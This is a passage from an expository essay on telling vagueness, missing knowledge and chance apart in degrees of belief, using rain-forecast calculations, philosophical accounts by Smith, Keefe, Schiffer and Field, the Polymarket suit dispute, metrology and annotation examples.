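| False (0) | 0.25 | 0 |
| Half true (0.5) | 0 | 0.25 |

If the statement is false, 0 is the better number, as probability theory requires. If it is half true, the minimum rule's 0.5 is better. So we have to decide the statement's truth value before we can score the numbers, and the two sides disagree about that value. An epistemicist can use Lindley's argument as it stands, because on that view "Ball b is red" is either true or false even if nobody can know which, but a degree theorist has no reason to accept step 2.

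Molinari extends the argument to some logics in which statements can have a status other than true or false. But he still requires the ideal belief in each statement to be either 1 or 0, so his result does not cover theories on which the ideal belief in a half-true statement is 0.5. Williams reports that similar arguments by de Finetti and others do extend to such theories. They lead to a generalised form of probability in which credences must still satisfy

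*b*(A and B) + *b*(A or B) = *b*(A) + *b*(B).

If A is "red" and B is "not red" for ball b, the minimum and maximum rules give 0.5 + 0.5 and ordinary probability gives 0 + 1, so both satisfy this condition.

*Uncertain Reasoning Using Maximum Entropy Inference* (2013) sensibly accepts de Finetti's argument for uncertainty about whether a precise statement is true, even when the event could never be repeated, and allows that some version of fuzzy logic may suit statements that are themselves vague. "The next passer-by will call ball b red" is precise enough to score, so Lindley's argument applies to a credence in it. The argument does not apply to the degree to which ball b is red, unless "red" has a hidden boundary.

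## Combine the three in one degree of belief and act on it

A forecaster who wants one number for "Will it rain heavily here tomorrow?" has to combine a vague word, missing knowledge and chance. For simplicity, suppose that rain will fall at one of three rates: 2, 8 or 20 millimetres an hour. Rain at 2 millimetres an hour is clearly not heavy, and rain at 20 clearly is. Rain at 8 is a borderline case, with a membership degree of 0.5 in "heavy".

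The forecaster has two models of the weather. She is sure that one gives the true chances, but she can't tell which, so she considers them equally credible. Her probability for any event is then the average of the two models' probabilities.

| | 2 mm an hour | 8 mm an hour | 20 mm an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of "heavy" | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Probability, dry model | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Probability, wet model | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
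| Probability, average | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

In 1968 Zadeh proposed a way to calculate the probability of what he called a fuzzy event, an event that someone describes with a vague word. You multiply the probability of each outcome by its membership degree and add up the results:

P(heavy) = 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.35.

This is the expected membership degree, the average degree of "heavy" that the forecaster would find over many days like tomorrow. If every degree is 0 or 1, the expected degree is an ordinary probability. The same calculation gives 0.2 under the dry model and 0.5 under the wet model, and 0.35 is halfway between them.

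The meaning of 0.35 depends on how the forecaster obtained the degrees. If 0.5 is the share of a group of speakers who would call rain at 8 millimetres an hour heavy, 0.35 is the probability that a randomly chosen member of the group, told tomorrow's rate, will call it heavy. If 0.5 measures similarity to a clear case of heavy rain, 0.35 is an expected similarity and does not mean that heavy rain falls on 35% of such days.

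### Removing one doubt at a time

If the forecaster learns which model is right, she no longer has epistemic uncertainty about the models and her figure moves to 0.2 or 0.5, but tomorrow's rain is still a matter of chance. When she reads the gauge tomorrow, the chance is gone too, and her figure becomes 0, 0.5 or 1.

| What the forecaster knows | Figure for "heavy" |
|---|---|
| Neither the right model nor the rate | 0.35 |
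| The dry model is right | 0.2 |
| The wet model is right | 0.5 |
| The rate was 2 mm an hour | 0 |
| The rate was 8 mm an hour | 0.5 |
| The rate was 20 mm an hour | 1 |

The forecaster's figure is 0.5 both when she has just learned that the wet model is right and when she has read 8 millimetres on the gauge. In the first case, the gauge reading may still change it to 0 or 1, but in the second, no further fact about the rain will change it.

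She can read the gauge without ever learning which model was right. A reading of 8 is twice as likely under the wet model, so her credence in that model should rise from 1/2 to 2/3. Her remaining doubt about the models matters for the next forecast, but is no longer relevant to whether this rain was heavy.

The weather service could also remove the vagueness by setting a threshold. If "heavy" means more than 10 millimetres an hour, the probability of heavy rain is 0.2, and if it means more than 5, the probability is 0.5. These happen to be the figures that the dry and wet models gave when "heavy" was undefined. So a change from 0.35 to 0.2 could mean that the forecaster has learned something about the weather, or only that the weather service has defined "heavy".

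### Smith's single degree of belief

Zadeh's average is only a calculation. The degree theorist Nicholas Smith turned the same average into a theory of rational belief, which he proposed in 2010 and defended in *Vagueness, uncertainty and degrees of belief* (2014). On his theory, a person's credence in a statement is its expected degree of truth:

credence in *S* = the sum of *P*(*w*) × (degree of truth of *S* in *w*) over all possible worlds *w*.

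Here *P*(*w*) is how likely the person thinks it is that *w* is the actual world. The rain question has three kinds of world, one for each rate. If we treat the membership degrees as degrees of truth, the forecaster's credence in "It will rain heavily tomorrow" is 0.35.

If a statement is precise, it is either true or false in each world, and Smith's formula gives an ordinary probability. If a person knows all the relevant facts, only one world is left, and their credence equals the statement's degree of truth there. Credences in compound statements then follow the minimum and maximum rules, which Smith accepts.

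The forecaster's situation combines the two. "The rain will be heavy or not heavy" is completely true at 2 and 20 millimetres an hour and half true at 8, so her credence in it is 0.5 + 0.15 + 0.2 = 0.85. Her credence in "The rain will be heavy and not heavy" is 0.15. The 0.85 depends on the maximum rule and the 0.15 on the minimum rule, but the 0.35 for "heavy" depends on neither.

Williams points out that someone who knows a statement is half true might have conflicting dispositions, judging it true half the time and false the other half, rather than a steady credence of 0.5. A theory that assigns degrees of truth to statements therefore needs a further argument to show how those degrees should guide belief.

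Smith follows the philosopher Frank Ramsey in treating a degree of belief as the strength of a person's tendency to act as if a statement were true. He argues that nobody can have two different strengths of this tendency for the same statement in the same circumstances, and so a person can have only one degree of belief in it.

Smith's example is "Fido is dangerous". You may not know how Fido usually behaves, and "dangerous" is vague. But when Fido barks, you will do one particular thing, and you can't both back away slowly and run screaming. Smith concludes that your tendency to act must have a single strength, however many factors contribute to it.

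Keefe (2017), in *Degrees of belief, expected and actual*, replies that a single action doesn't require a single strength of belief. A tendency may never show in what a person does, and the same tendency can fit many different actions. This seems right. One person who backs away from Fido may be fairly sure that he bites but doubt that his bites are bad enough to count as dangerous, while another who backs away may have no idea whether he bites. Only the second would learn much from asking the owner whether Fido bites.

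### Bob, Cam and a cup of coffee

Keefe's main objection is that Smith's formula relies on facts about truth where it should rely on a person's judgement. Suppose that Bob and Cam both know Tek's exact height, and that Tek is a borderline case of "tall". Bob is slightly more inclined than Cam to call Tek tall, and if they both had to draw a boundary, Bob would draw it lower.

Smith's account doesn't allow Bob a higher credence in "Tek is tall" than the other man, though it is natural to say he has one. Both men know the facts, so only one possible world is left, and both credences must equal the degree to which "Tek is tall" is true in that world. If that degree is 0.4, everyone who knows Tek's height has a credence of 0.4.

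Keefe considers the reply that ordinary probability theory also uses objective truth values. She answers that it still leaves room for disagreement, because each person decides how likely each world is. Once Bob and Cam know Tek's height, they also agree on how likely each world is, so nothing in Smith's formula can differ between them.

Smith could say that his theory describes ideal credences, so at least one of Bob and Cam must be misjudging Tek. But he also holds that many assignments of degrees of truth are acceptable, and Bob's and Cam's judgements might each match one. Even if Bob or Cam is wrong, an account of belief must be able to describe mistaken beliefs.

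Keefe says a formula that captured both kinds of judgement would need to use the degree to which each person *judges* the statement to be true in each world. For the rain question, suppose Bob judges "heavy" to be 0.7 true at 8 millimetres an hour and Cam judges it to be 0.3 true. They accept the same probabilities for the weather, so Bob's figure for tomorrow is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.41, and Cam's is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.29. They disagree only about the word "heavy", but someone who saw only the two figures might think they disagreed about the weather.

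Keefe also doubts that people's tendencies to act follow degrees of truth. In an example she adapts from Edgington, someone who wants coffee may not want a borderline mixture of coffee and tea at all, and may still not want it if it is made a little more like coffee. If credence were a tendency to act, this person's credence in "That is coffee" would be zero for the whole range of mixtures, even though some are much closer to coffee than others.

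Keefe grants that this person may really want something that is definitely coffee, which would explain the coffee case. But people's desires can weaken in other ways. Someone might be happy with the first few borderline cases and then quickly lose interest, and this pattern matches neither "coffee" nor "definitely coffee".

The tendency does rise smoothly in some cases, such as choosing a player for a basketball team when taller is always better. But the person choosing then needs only beliefs about who is taller than whom, so we can't infer their credence in "He is tall" from their choices.

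Comparing credences that involve different words is harder still. Keefe imagines asking someone who wants a red ball and a big rabbit equally to choose between a borderline case of each. The person might well pick one arbitrarily, and the choice would then be poor evidence of which credence was higher.

Keefe concludes that we shouldn't expect a theory of vagueness to assign people a particular attitude to borderline cases. People may half-believe that rain at 8 millimetres an hour is heavy, say they don't know, decline to answer or call it "heavy-ish". This fits the surveys, in which students' answers varied widely. She does allow that numbers, such as the share of sharpenings on which a statement is true, can sometimes be useful for modelling beliefs. The forecaster can use 0.35 in this way without claiming that anyone has exactly that credence.

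### Schiffer's two kinds of partial belief

The philosopher Stephen Schiffer thinks there are two kinds of partial belief, which Smith denies. Standard partial belief is ordinary credence. Vagueness-related partial belief is the ambivalence people feel about a borderline case, when they are drawn towards both answers without thinking that one is the hidden truth.

Wright (2006), in *Vagueness-related Partial Belief and the Constitution of Borderline Cases*, sets out several differences that Schiffer sees between standard and vagueness-related partial beliefs. People could have standard partial beliefs even if their language were perfectly precise. These beliefs express ignorance, and people who have them usually think they could be better placed to judge. Standard partial beliefs also lead to beliefs about what is likely.

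Wright illustrates the contrast with soldiers marching past in order of height, tallest first. An onlooker gradually becomes less confident that the men in front of her are tall, but she does not think she is missing some further fact. It would be odd for her to say that these men are less *likely* to be tall than the ones before, though it would make perfect sense to say they are less likely to be over 5 feet 10 inches.

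In Schiffer's central example, someone plucks out the actor Tom Cruise's hairs one at a time, and he gains a little fat with each hair he loses, until he is a borderline case of both "bald" and "fat". An onlooker can't weigh him or count his hairs. Suppose her credence is 0.6 that he weighs more than 220 pounds and 0.6 that he has fewer than 7,000 hairs. If she regards these as independent, her credence that both are true should be 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. She should therefore lean towards accepting each claim but reject the two together.

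Suppose she is just inclined to agree that Tom is fat, and just inclined to agree that he is bald. It doesn't seem irrational for her to be equally inclined to agree that he is both fat and bald. Schiffer concludes that vagueness-related beliefs do not follow the rules of probability. He proposes the minimum rule for "and" and the maximum rule for "or".

Wright notes that this would be a serious problem for epistemicists. If "fat" and "bald" have hidden cutoffs, the onlooker is ignorant of four sharp facts, and her beliefs about all four should follow the same rules. An epistemicist could answer that her doubts about "fat" and "bald" may not be independent. If she suspects that the ordinary standards for such words are either all loose or all strict, probability theory itself can give a figure close to the minimum. But this answer is less convincing when the words are less alike. MacFarlane,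 in *The Things We (Sorta Kinda) Believe*, describes a man who is a borderline case of "bald", "thin" and "nice", and it is hard to see why those three cutoffs should be linked.

Schiffer also has a way to combine the two kinds of belief when a person doesn't know all the facts. According to MacFarlane, his basic law is that four numbers must add up to 1: the standard and vagueness-related beliefs in a statement, and the standard and vagueness-related beliefs in its negation. For tomorrow's rain they are:

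| | Heavy | Not heavy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard belief | 0.2, from the 20 mm rate | 0.5, from the 2 mm rate |
| Vagueness-related belief | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 |

The two beliefs in "heavy" add up to 0.35, which is Smith's figure, so in this example Schiffer separates two amounts that Smith adds together. After a reading of 8, both standard beliefs drop to 0 and both vagueness-related beliefs rise to 0.5.

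MacFarlane finds the idea of two kinds of partial belief compelling but shows that Schiffer's rules don't yet work. One problem comes from the minimum rule. Suppose Tek is slightly taller than Tim, and someone believes "Tek is tall" to degree 0.5 and "Tim is tall" to degree 0.4. "Tek is not tall" then also has degree 0.5, so the rule gives 0.4 to both "Tim and Tek are both tall" and "Tim is tall and Tek is not". But the second statement is absurd, because Tek is taller.

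Another problem is that the four numbers don't always add up to 1. MacFarlane imagines that John is unsure how many hairs Frank has and how tall Mary is. Depending on the number of hairs, John might be certain that Frank is bald, certain that Frank isn't, or ambivalent, and his view of whether Mary is tall depends on her height in the same way. John's four numbers for "Frank is bald" add up to 1, and so do his four numbers for "Mary is tall". But when MacFarlane applies Schiffer's rules to "Frank is bald and Mary is tall", the four numbers for that sentence add up to 0.97.

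The missing 0.03 comes from taking the minimum of two averages. If John works out the degree of "Frank is bald and Mary is tall" for each combination of hair count and height, and then takes the average, the four numbers are 0.06, 0.44, 0.307 and 0.193, which add up to 1. This does not fix the case of Tek and Tim, because the minimum rule would still give the absurd result even if John knew both men's heights exactly.

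Wright himself objects to Schiffer's further claim that vagueness *consists* in people's tendency to have this special kind of belief. A neurological disorder might give someone the same ambivalent attitude to "It will snow tomorrow", but that wouldn't make the statement vague. Schiffer therefore requires the attitude to come from the person's concept. But Wright argues that if something about the concept "tall" makes people ambivalent, the vagueness is already in the concept and the ambivalence is only an effect of it.

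So feeling torn over a question doesn't by itself show that its wording is vague, and the observation test is a more reliable way to tell.

### Field's credences that add up to less than 1

*Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* (Field, 2000) starts instead from the idea that if we already know everything relevant about Joe's finances and he is a borderline case of "rich", it is misguided even to speculate about whether he is rich. A credence of 0.5 would be speculation, like a guess about a coin toss.

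Field therefore proposes that a person's credence in a statement is the probability that it is *determinately* true, meaning that it is true and not a borderline case:

*Q*(*A*) = *P*(determinately *A*).

For tomorrow's rain, this gives a credence of 0.2 in "heavy" and 0.5 in "not heavy". They add up to 0.7, and the missing 0.3 is the probability of a borderline rate. After a reading of 8, both credences are 0. If the forecaster were sure that the rate would be either 2 or 20, the two credences would add up to 1, as they do for any precise statement and its negation.

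Field keeps classical logic, so the credence in "heavy or not heavy" is always 1. The credence in an "or" statement can therefore be greater than the sum of the credences in its parts, even when the parts can't both be true. The statistician Glenn Shafer had already developed a theory of such belief functions in the 1970s, for reasons unrelated to vagueness.

Oddly, the forecaster therefore has the same credence in "The rain will be heavy" and "The rain will be determinately heavy", although the second claim is stronger. Field replies that the two claims differ in how much she disbelieves them. Her credence is 0.5 in "not heavy" but 0.8 in "not determinately heavy", because the latter also includes her credence in the borderline rate (assuming that 8 is a clear borderline case).

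On this account, a sum below 1 is a sign of vagueness, but it can also arise if the forecaster refuses to average her two models and reports only the lower of their two probabilities for each statement. For "more than 10 millimetres an hour" this is 0.1, and for "10 millimetres an hour or less" it is 0.7. They add up to 0.8, although neither statement is vague.

Field responds to this problem by pointing out that lowest probabilities usually break one of the laws that Shafer's functions obey, and that they leave out much of what the full set of probabilities contains. This defends the theory well, but a reader who sees only two published figures that sum to less than 1 still can't tell whether the gap came from the forecaster's models or from the word "heavy" unless she says which.

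These are the figures for a fair coin and for the rain under each account. Each cell lists the figure for "heads" or "heavy" first, then the figure for its negation.

| Account | Fair coin, before the toss | Rain measured at 8 mm an hour | Tomorrow's rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.35, 0.65 |
| Schiffer, standard belief | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0.2, 0.5 |
| Schiffer, vagueness-related belief | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.15, 0.15 |
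| Field | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0.2, 0.5 |

Field's credences match Schiffer's standard beliefs in all three cases. The two philosophers disagree about whether to add anything for the borderline case. Only Smith's figures are the same for the coin and the measured rain.

### When equal credences call for different actions

Even Smith thinks people should sometimes act differently on equal credences. A 40-cent ticket that pays one dollar if a fair coin lands heads is a good buy. But Smith says you shouldn't bet at all on a statement when its vagueness could matter, because nobody could settle the bet. So you shouldn't buy a similar ticket on whether rain measured at 8 millimetres an hour is heavy, although your credence is 0.5 in both cases. Keefe uses this against him, arguing that the combined figure is of little use by itself if you need to know where the 0.5 came from before you can act on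 it.

Smith also describes bets that pay out in proportion to how true a statement is, and uses them to argue that someone who follows his theory can't fall victim to a Dutch book. Keefe objects that such bets are unworkable because nobody could agree on the payout. They would work if the ticket listed the payouts in advance, for example, nothing for 2 millimetres an hour, 50 cents for 8 and a dollar for 20. The forecaster's fair price would then be 35 cents. But this is a bet on the gauge, and the ticket doesn't need the word "heavy".

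*Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Rational Decision* (2025) makes a more general objection to Smith. It argues that two rational people can have the same preferences and overall credence and still make different decisions, because their credences come from different sources. It concludes that the different kinds of degree of belief should not be merged.

Some cases support the first part of this argument. Suppose a film crew is shooting a street scene with a rain machine. The camera's ordinary cover keeps out rain of up to 10 millimetres an hour. Heavier rain will ruin the camera, which costs $10,000. The crew can hire a waterproof housing for $2,000.

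On Monday, the operator will toss a fair coin and set the machine to 20 millimetres an hour for heads and 2 for tails. On Tuesday, he will set it to 8. With the same degrees as before, the crew's credence in "The rain will be heavy" is 0.5 for both days.

| | Monday (coin) | Tuesday (borderline case) |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in "heavy" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected loss without the housing | $5,000 | $0 |
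| Cost of the housing | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Better choice | Hire it | Don't hire it |
| Most worth paying to learn the rate in advance | $1,000 | $0 |

The last row assumes that the crew could wait for the information before deciding. On Monday, they would hire the housing only if the coin landed heads, for an average cost of $1,000 instead of $2,000. On Tuesday, they already know the rate, so they have no information to pay for.

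A borderline case can call for more caution than a coin toss. If the cover kept out only 5 millimetres an hour and the housing cost $6,000 to hire, the crew should hire it on Tuesday, because the camera would certainly be ruined without it. On Monday, the expected loss without the housing would still be $5,000, so taking the risk would be cheaper on average.

Smith has a reasonable answer to this example. The crew's decision depends on whether the rate is above the cover's limit of 10 millimetres an hour, and their credence that it is above that limit is 0.5 on Monday and 0 on Tuesday. They can have one credence in each statement and still choose correctly, as long as they use the right statement. So the example shows that a credence in "heavy" can't replace probabilities for the rates, but it doesn't show that there are two kinds of credence.

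*Vagueness and Decision* (Bacon, 2018) discusses a general form of this idea. If vagueness belongs to language more fundamentally than to the propositions people believe, it is natural to think that a person's attitudes to precise propositions fully determine what they should rationally do. This works well for the camera, because water damages it whatever anyone calls the rain.

It works less well when something depends on the word itself. Suppose the actors' contract promises a bonus for working in "heavy rain". On Monday, everyone will know whether the crew owes the bonus once the coin has landed. On Tuesday, the actors could reasonably ask for it and the crew could reasonably refuse, and measuring the water again wouldn't help. The crew should put money aside for Monday, but for Tuesday they should agree on a cutoff with the actors before filming starts. One can still describe this using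 precise propositions, such as that the actors will complain or that an arbitrator would rule in their favor, but the crew would have to know that "heavy" is vague to think of them.

Some decisions need only the single number. Suppose the crew agrees to pay each actor $200 multiplied by the degree to which the rain is heavy. The expected payment is $100 on both days, so a crew that cares only about average cost can treat the days alike. The expected loss depends only on Zadeh's average whenever the loss from each outcome is a fixed amount plus a fixed multiple of its membership degree. Few real losses are like this, because cameras, drains and rivers tend to have limits that don't match anyone's use of "heavy".

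### What to report besides the single number

Even someone who knows the three rates and their degrees can infer little from tomorrow's figure of 0.35 for "heavy" alone. The probability of rain at 20 millimetres an hour could be anything from 0 to 0.35. If it is 0, the probability of rain at 8 is 0.7. If it is 0.35, the rate is sure to be either 2 or 20, and "heavy" will either clearly apply or clearly not apply.

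The forecaster can avoid this by publishing the probability of each rate under each model, the weight she gives each model, and the degree of "heavy" for each rate. She should also say how she obtained the degrees, for example by asking 100 local people or by choosing them herself. Readers can calculate 0.35 from these figures and also answer their own questions. A householder whose gutter overflows at more than 10 millimetres an hour can see that the probability of overflow is 0.2 on average, but 0.1 under the dry model and 0.3 under the wet one. A reader who thinks 8 millimetres an hour is clearly heavy can change its degree to 1 and get 0.5.

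If the degrees are shares of speakers, the forecaster can also report how much each source contributes to the doubt about whether a randomly chosen speaker will call tomorrow's rain heavy. As with the coins, the law of total variance divides a variance of 0.2275 into 0.13 from randomness in the weather, 0.075 from differences in how people use "heavy" and 0.0225 from not knowing which model is right. For this question, finding out which model is right would remove only about a tenth of the variance.

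## Word questions and record data so that the three stay apart

It is best to separate vagueness, missing knowledge and chance when writing the question or entering the data, because a single figure such as the forecaster's 0.35 for "heavy" is hard to separate into these parts afterwards.

### The clarity test

Ronald Howard, a Stanford engineer who helped found decision analysis, proposed the clarity test for checking how a question is worded. A question passes if a clairvoyant who knows every fact about the past and future, but makes no judgement calls, could answer it without asking what any of its words mean.

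The genie of Singpurwalla and Booker could sort every man into "tall" or "not tall". Howard's clairvoyant could report a man's height, and even how many passers-by would call him tall, but would not choose a cutoff. The clarity test therefore detects vagueness in the same way as the observation test, but people can apply it to a question before anyone has attached a probability to it. Neither test separates chance from missing knowledge.

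"Will it rain heavily here on Tuesday?" fails the test. A forecaster might improve it in stages:

1. "Will more than 10 millimetres of rain an hour fall in the city on Tuesday?" This replaces "heavily" with a number, but the clairvoyant would still have to ask which part of the city matters and whether a one-minute burst counts.
2. "Will the airport rain gauge collect more than 10 millimetres in any clock hour on Tuesday?" This fixes the place and the period. But the gauge might break down, or the weather service might later correct its figures.
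3. "At noon on Wednesday, will the weather service's website show more than 10 millimetres for the airport gauge in any clock hour of Tuesday, local time? If the figure for any hour is missing, the question is void." The clairvoyant could answer this one.

With the third wording, two forecasters who agree about the weather should give the same figure, even if they mean different things by "heavy". Other people can also check their forecasts. If a forecaster says 30% on a hundred days, the answer should be "yes" on about 30 of them, and nobody has to argue about which ones.

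The clearer question may no longer be the one people cared about. Nine millimetres in each of three successive hours could flood a street, and nine millimetres in ten minutes would soak a wedding party, but the answer would be "no" both times. If a storm hit the airport but missed the city, the answer would be "yes".

One remedy is to base the question on the decision it will inform. The couple getting married need the probability of any rain at the venue between two and four o'clock, and may not care what counts as "heavy". If the forecast has many readers, the forecaster can ask the same question with cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 millimetres, and each reader can use the cutoff closest to their needs.

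### The president's suit

A dispute on the betting site Polymarket in 2025 shows what can happen when a question fails the clarity test. Polymarket's users buy "yes" or "no" shares in a future event. A share pays one dollar if it is right and nothing if wrong, so people often read the price of a "yes" share as the probability of the event. On 22 May, trading opened on the question "Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?"

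The Ukrainian president usually appeared in military-style clothes. At a NATO summit in late June he wore a tailored jacket and a button-up shirt, according to 404 Media's *Polymarket Gamblers Go to War Over Whether Zelenskyy Wore a Suit*. A Polymarket account run by community members posted that he had worn a suit. Many news outlets also called the outfit a suit, but other traders insisted it wasn't.

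Polymarket leaves such disputes to UMA, a system in which the holders of a crypto token vote on the answer. Each holder's voting power depends on how many tokens they have staked. Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* gives the results of three votes:

| Dispute | Winning answer | Share of voting power | Share for "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 June | No suit yet | 92.74% | 7.26% |
| 30 June | No suit yet | 93.76% | 6.00% |
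| 4 July | No suit | 93.25% | 5.44% |

The final answer on 8 July was "no". By then, traders had bought and sold $242 million worth of shares. This is more than the winners took from the losers, because the total counts a share again each time someone resells it.

The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* differs slightly, reporting that the market first resolved to "yes" on 1 July before a challenge overturned it. "Yes" did not win any of the three votes, so the first result may have been a proposed answer that stood only until someone disputed it.

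The photographs did not end the argument because it was about whether the word "suit" covered an outfit like this one. Everyone could see the jacket and the shirt, so a sharper picture or a statement from the tailor would not have helped. The Defiant reported that UMA's voters had already faced a similar case in May, when they decided that the clothes Zelensky wore to a meeting in Rome were not a suit.

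The traders also disagreed about what the question was. According to DL News, a member of the UMA community told others in an online chat that the rules were about whether the media believed it was a suit, not whether the voters did. One trader said there were more than enough articles to show a "credible reporting consensus". But "credible" and "consensus" are vague too, so a clairvoyant who had read every newspaper would still have to ask which ones counted and how many of them had to agree.

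Some of the losers accused large token holders of manipulating the vote. Vague wording makes such an accusation hard to prove or refute, because an honest "no" and a dishonest "no" look the same. If the question had been whether Zelensky wore a tie, anyone could have checked the answer against the photographs.

Polymarket had a similar problem later that year with a question about itself. Traders bet more than $59 million on whether its American platform would go "live" before the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025). In November the company opened the platform to a small group of testers, and traders disagreed about whether this counted as "live". The meaning of the word was unclear even though the company knew exactly who had access.

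### The probability of a "yes" ruling

A trader who bought "yes" was really betting on how UMA's voters would rule. That can differ a good deal from a bet on the president's clothes. Suppose that, before the summit, a trader thought Zelensky's smartest outfit of the month would be one of these:

| Smartest outfit | Probability of the outfit | Share of the public who would call it a suit | Probability that the voters rule "yes" |
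|---|---|---|---|
| Military-style clothes | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Tailored jacket, no tie | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Matching jacket and trousers, with a tie | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

The probability that a randomly chosen member of the public will call the outfit a suit is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.2. The probability of a "yes" ruling is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.12, so the trader should pay no more than 12 cents for a "yes" share. A newspaper that reported this price as a 12% chance of Zelensky wearing a suit would be misreporting it, because the price is a forecast of how voters will rule.

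If Zelensky then appears in the tailored jacket without a tie, the outfit is no longer uncertain but the ruling still is, and a "yes" share is worth 10 cents. If the price stays well away from both zero and a dollar after everyone has seen the event, that suggests traders are now betting on how the judges will rule. The decision about the clothes in Rome was good evidence of how the voters would rule on a similar outfit, but no evidence of what Zelensky would wear next.

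Bloomberg Law's *Millions on Polymarket Decided by Anonymous Crypto Holders* (2025) presents it as a problem that anonymous traders sometimes decide Polymarket outcomes. Named judges would be easier to hold to account, but the probability that something happened could still differ from the probability that they would rule it had. A lawyer may think her client was probably not negligent and still expect the jury to find that he was. She needs the probability of that finding to decide whether to settle, but she would mislead her client if she gave it as her view of what he had done.

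A question can also explicitly include the judges, so that it is clearly about their judgments as well as the thing being judged. For example, "Will at least three of these five named tailors, when shown the photographs, call the outfit a suit?" passes the clarity test if the tailors must answer yes or no by a set date.

### Quantities that nobody has fully defined

Scientists have a similar problem when they measure something they haven't defined exactly. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) publishes the international vocabulary of metrology, the science of measurement. The vocabulary defines *definitional uncertainty* as the part of measurement uncertainty that comes from "the finite amount of detail in the definition of a measurand". A measurand is the quantity someone intends to measure.

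Suppose an engineer asks for the length of a one-metre steel bar "at room temperature". The bar grows by about 0.0115 millimetres for each degree Celsius. If room temperature means anything from 18 to 24 degrees, two correct answers can differ by about 0.07 millimetres. A laser can measure the length very precisely at any one of those temperatures, but it can't show which one the engineer meant.

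Metrologists usually express an uncertainty as a standard deviation, and they combine independent ones by adding their squares and taking the square root. If every temperature in the range counts equally, the definition contributes about 0.02 millimetres:

| Definition | Uncertainty from the instrument (mm) | Uncertainty from the definition (mm) | Total (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "At room temperature" | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.036 |
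| "At room temperature" | 0.003 | 0.02 | 0.020 |
| "At 20 degrees" | 0.003 | close to 0 | 0.003 |

With the loose definition, an instrument ten times as good reduces the total uncertainty by less than half. JCGM describes definitional uncertainty as the practical minimum for any measurement of that quantity. It also notes that this minimum changes with the detail of the definition, which is why specifying 20 degrees helps so much.

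If two careful laboratories' results differ by more than instrument error can explain, the laboratories may have measured slightly different things. They should compare their definitions before buying better equipment.

The calculation behind the 0.02 in the table treats the temperature as an unknown fact, although the engineer may never have had a particular temperature in mind. This is a convenient way to get a total, but a laboratory should report the part that comes from the definition separately. Otherwise, a reader may think that more measurements would reduce it.

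### When a species counts as endangered

Ecologists often deal with unclear words and missing data at the same time. In 2002, Helen Regan, Mark Colyvan and Mark Burgman published a taxonomy that divides uncertainty in ecology and conservation biology into two main branches. Epistemic uncertainty concerns facts, and includes measurement error and doubt about which model is right. Linguistic uncertainty comes from language, and includes vagueness, ambiguity, dependence on context and statements that are not specific enough.

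One of their examples of a vague term is "endangered". Under the rules of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), one way for a species to qualify is to have fewer than 250 mature individuals. Suppose ecologists survey a rare frog and estimate that there are 240 adults, with a plausible range from 200 to 280. They don't know whether the frog meets the criterion, but they could find out with a better survey. If they counted exactly 251 adults, though, people could still reasonably ask whether the species was endangered in the ordinary sense, because losing two frogs would change its official category but hardly affect its prospects.

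Regan, Colyvan and Burgman, in *A Proposal for Fuzzy International Union for the Conservation of Nature (IUCN) Categories*, argue that the usual remedy of precise definitions creates new problems. They propose using fuzzy sets, which they say would preserve the vagueness of the categories without making the scheme less useful. For example, the degree of "endangered" might fall steadily from 1 at 200 adults to 0 at 300. A species with 249 adults would have a degree of 0.51 and one with 251 a degree of 0.49, which reflects how similar their situations are.

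A conservation agency that can afford to protect only some species would still have to draw a line. It would also need to keep the degree separate from the uncertainty about the count. For the frog, the estimate of 240 gives a degree of 0.6, but the plausible range of counts gives degrees from 0.2 to 1.

The 2002 taxonomy is less helpful for separating chance from missing knowledge because it puts natural variation and inherent randomness in the epistemic branch, alongside measurement error. An agency that uses it should therefore keep separate records of its doubt about how many frogs there are now and its doubt about how many will happen to survive the winter.

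### Why annotators disagree

Researchers often pay people to label texts or images, and several people may label the same item. When these annotators disagree, someone may have made a mistake, the annotators may have seen too little context, or the item may be a borderline case.

*Annotation Uncertainty in the Context of Grammatical Change* (Merten, Wever and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem in a project on Middle Low German, a language of northern Germany. The project's 1.4 million words come mainly from legal texts of the thirteenth to seventeenth centuries. The phrase *de wile* literally meant "the while", but it was turning into a conjunction meaning "as long as". In some passages it has features of both uses, so even an expert could hesitate over how to label it.

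Other doubts in the project come from the annotators' inexperience, since none of them grew up speaking the language. For example, subordinate clauses from the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries often lack an auxiliary verb that a modern German reader would expect. A new annotator might take this for a scribe's mistake, but someone who has read enough of the texts knows it was normal.

The project lets annotators rate each possible label on a four-step scale: definitely excluded, possible but unlikely, not implausible, or completely plausible. Merten and colleagues point out that these ratings can be ambiguous. If an annotator rates "conjunction" as completely plausible and "noun phrase" as not implausible, she may think that only one label is correct and lean towards "conjunction", or that both apply and "conjunction" fits better. They suggest also asking whether the labels exclude each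 other or can both apply.

Merten and colleagues admit that annotators can't always tell whether their doubt comes from the language or from their own lack of knowledge. In their experience, annotators are far more likely to blame their own lack of knowledge. The data may therefore contain too few in-between cases, which show how the grammar was changing. Researchers could check this by asking the annotators again after they have read more texts. Doubts that came from inexperience should become rarer, while doubts about phrases that really were between two categories should remain.

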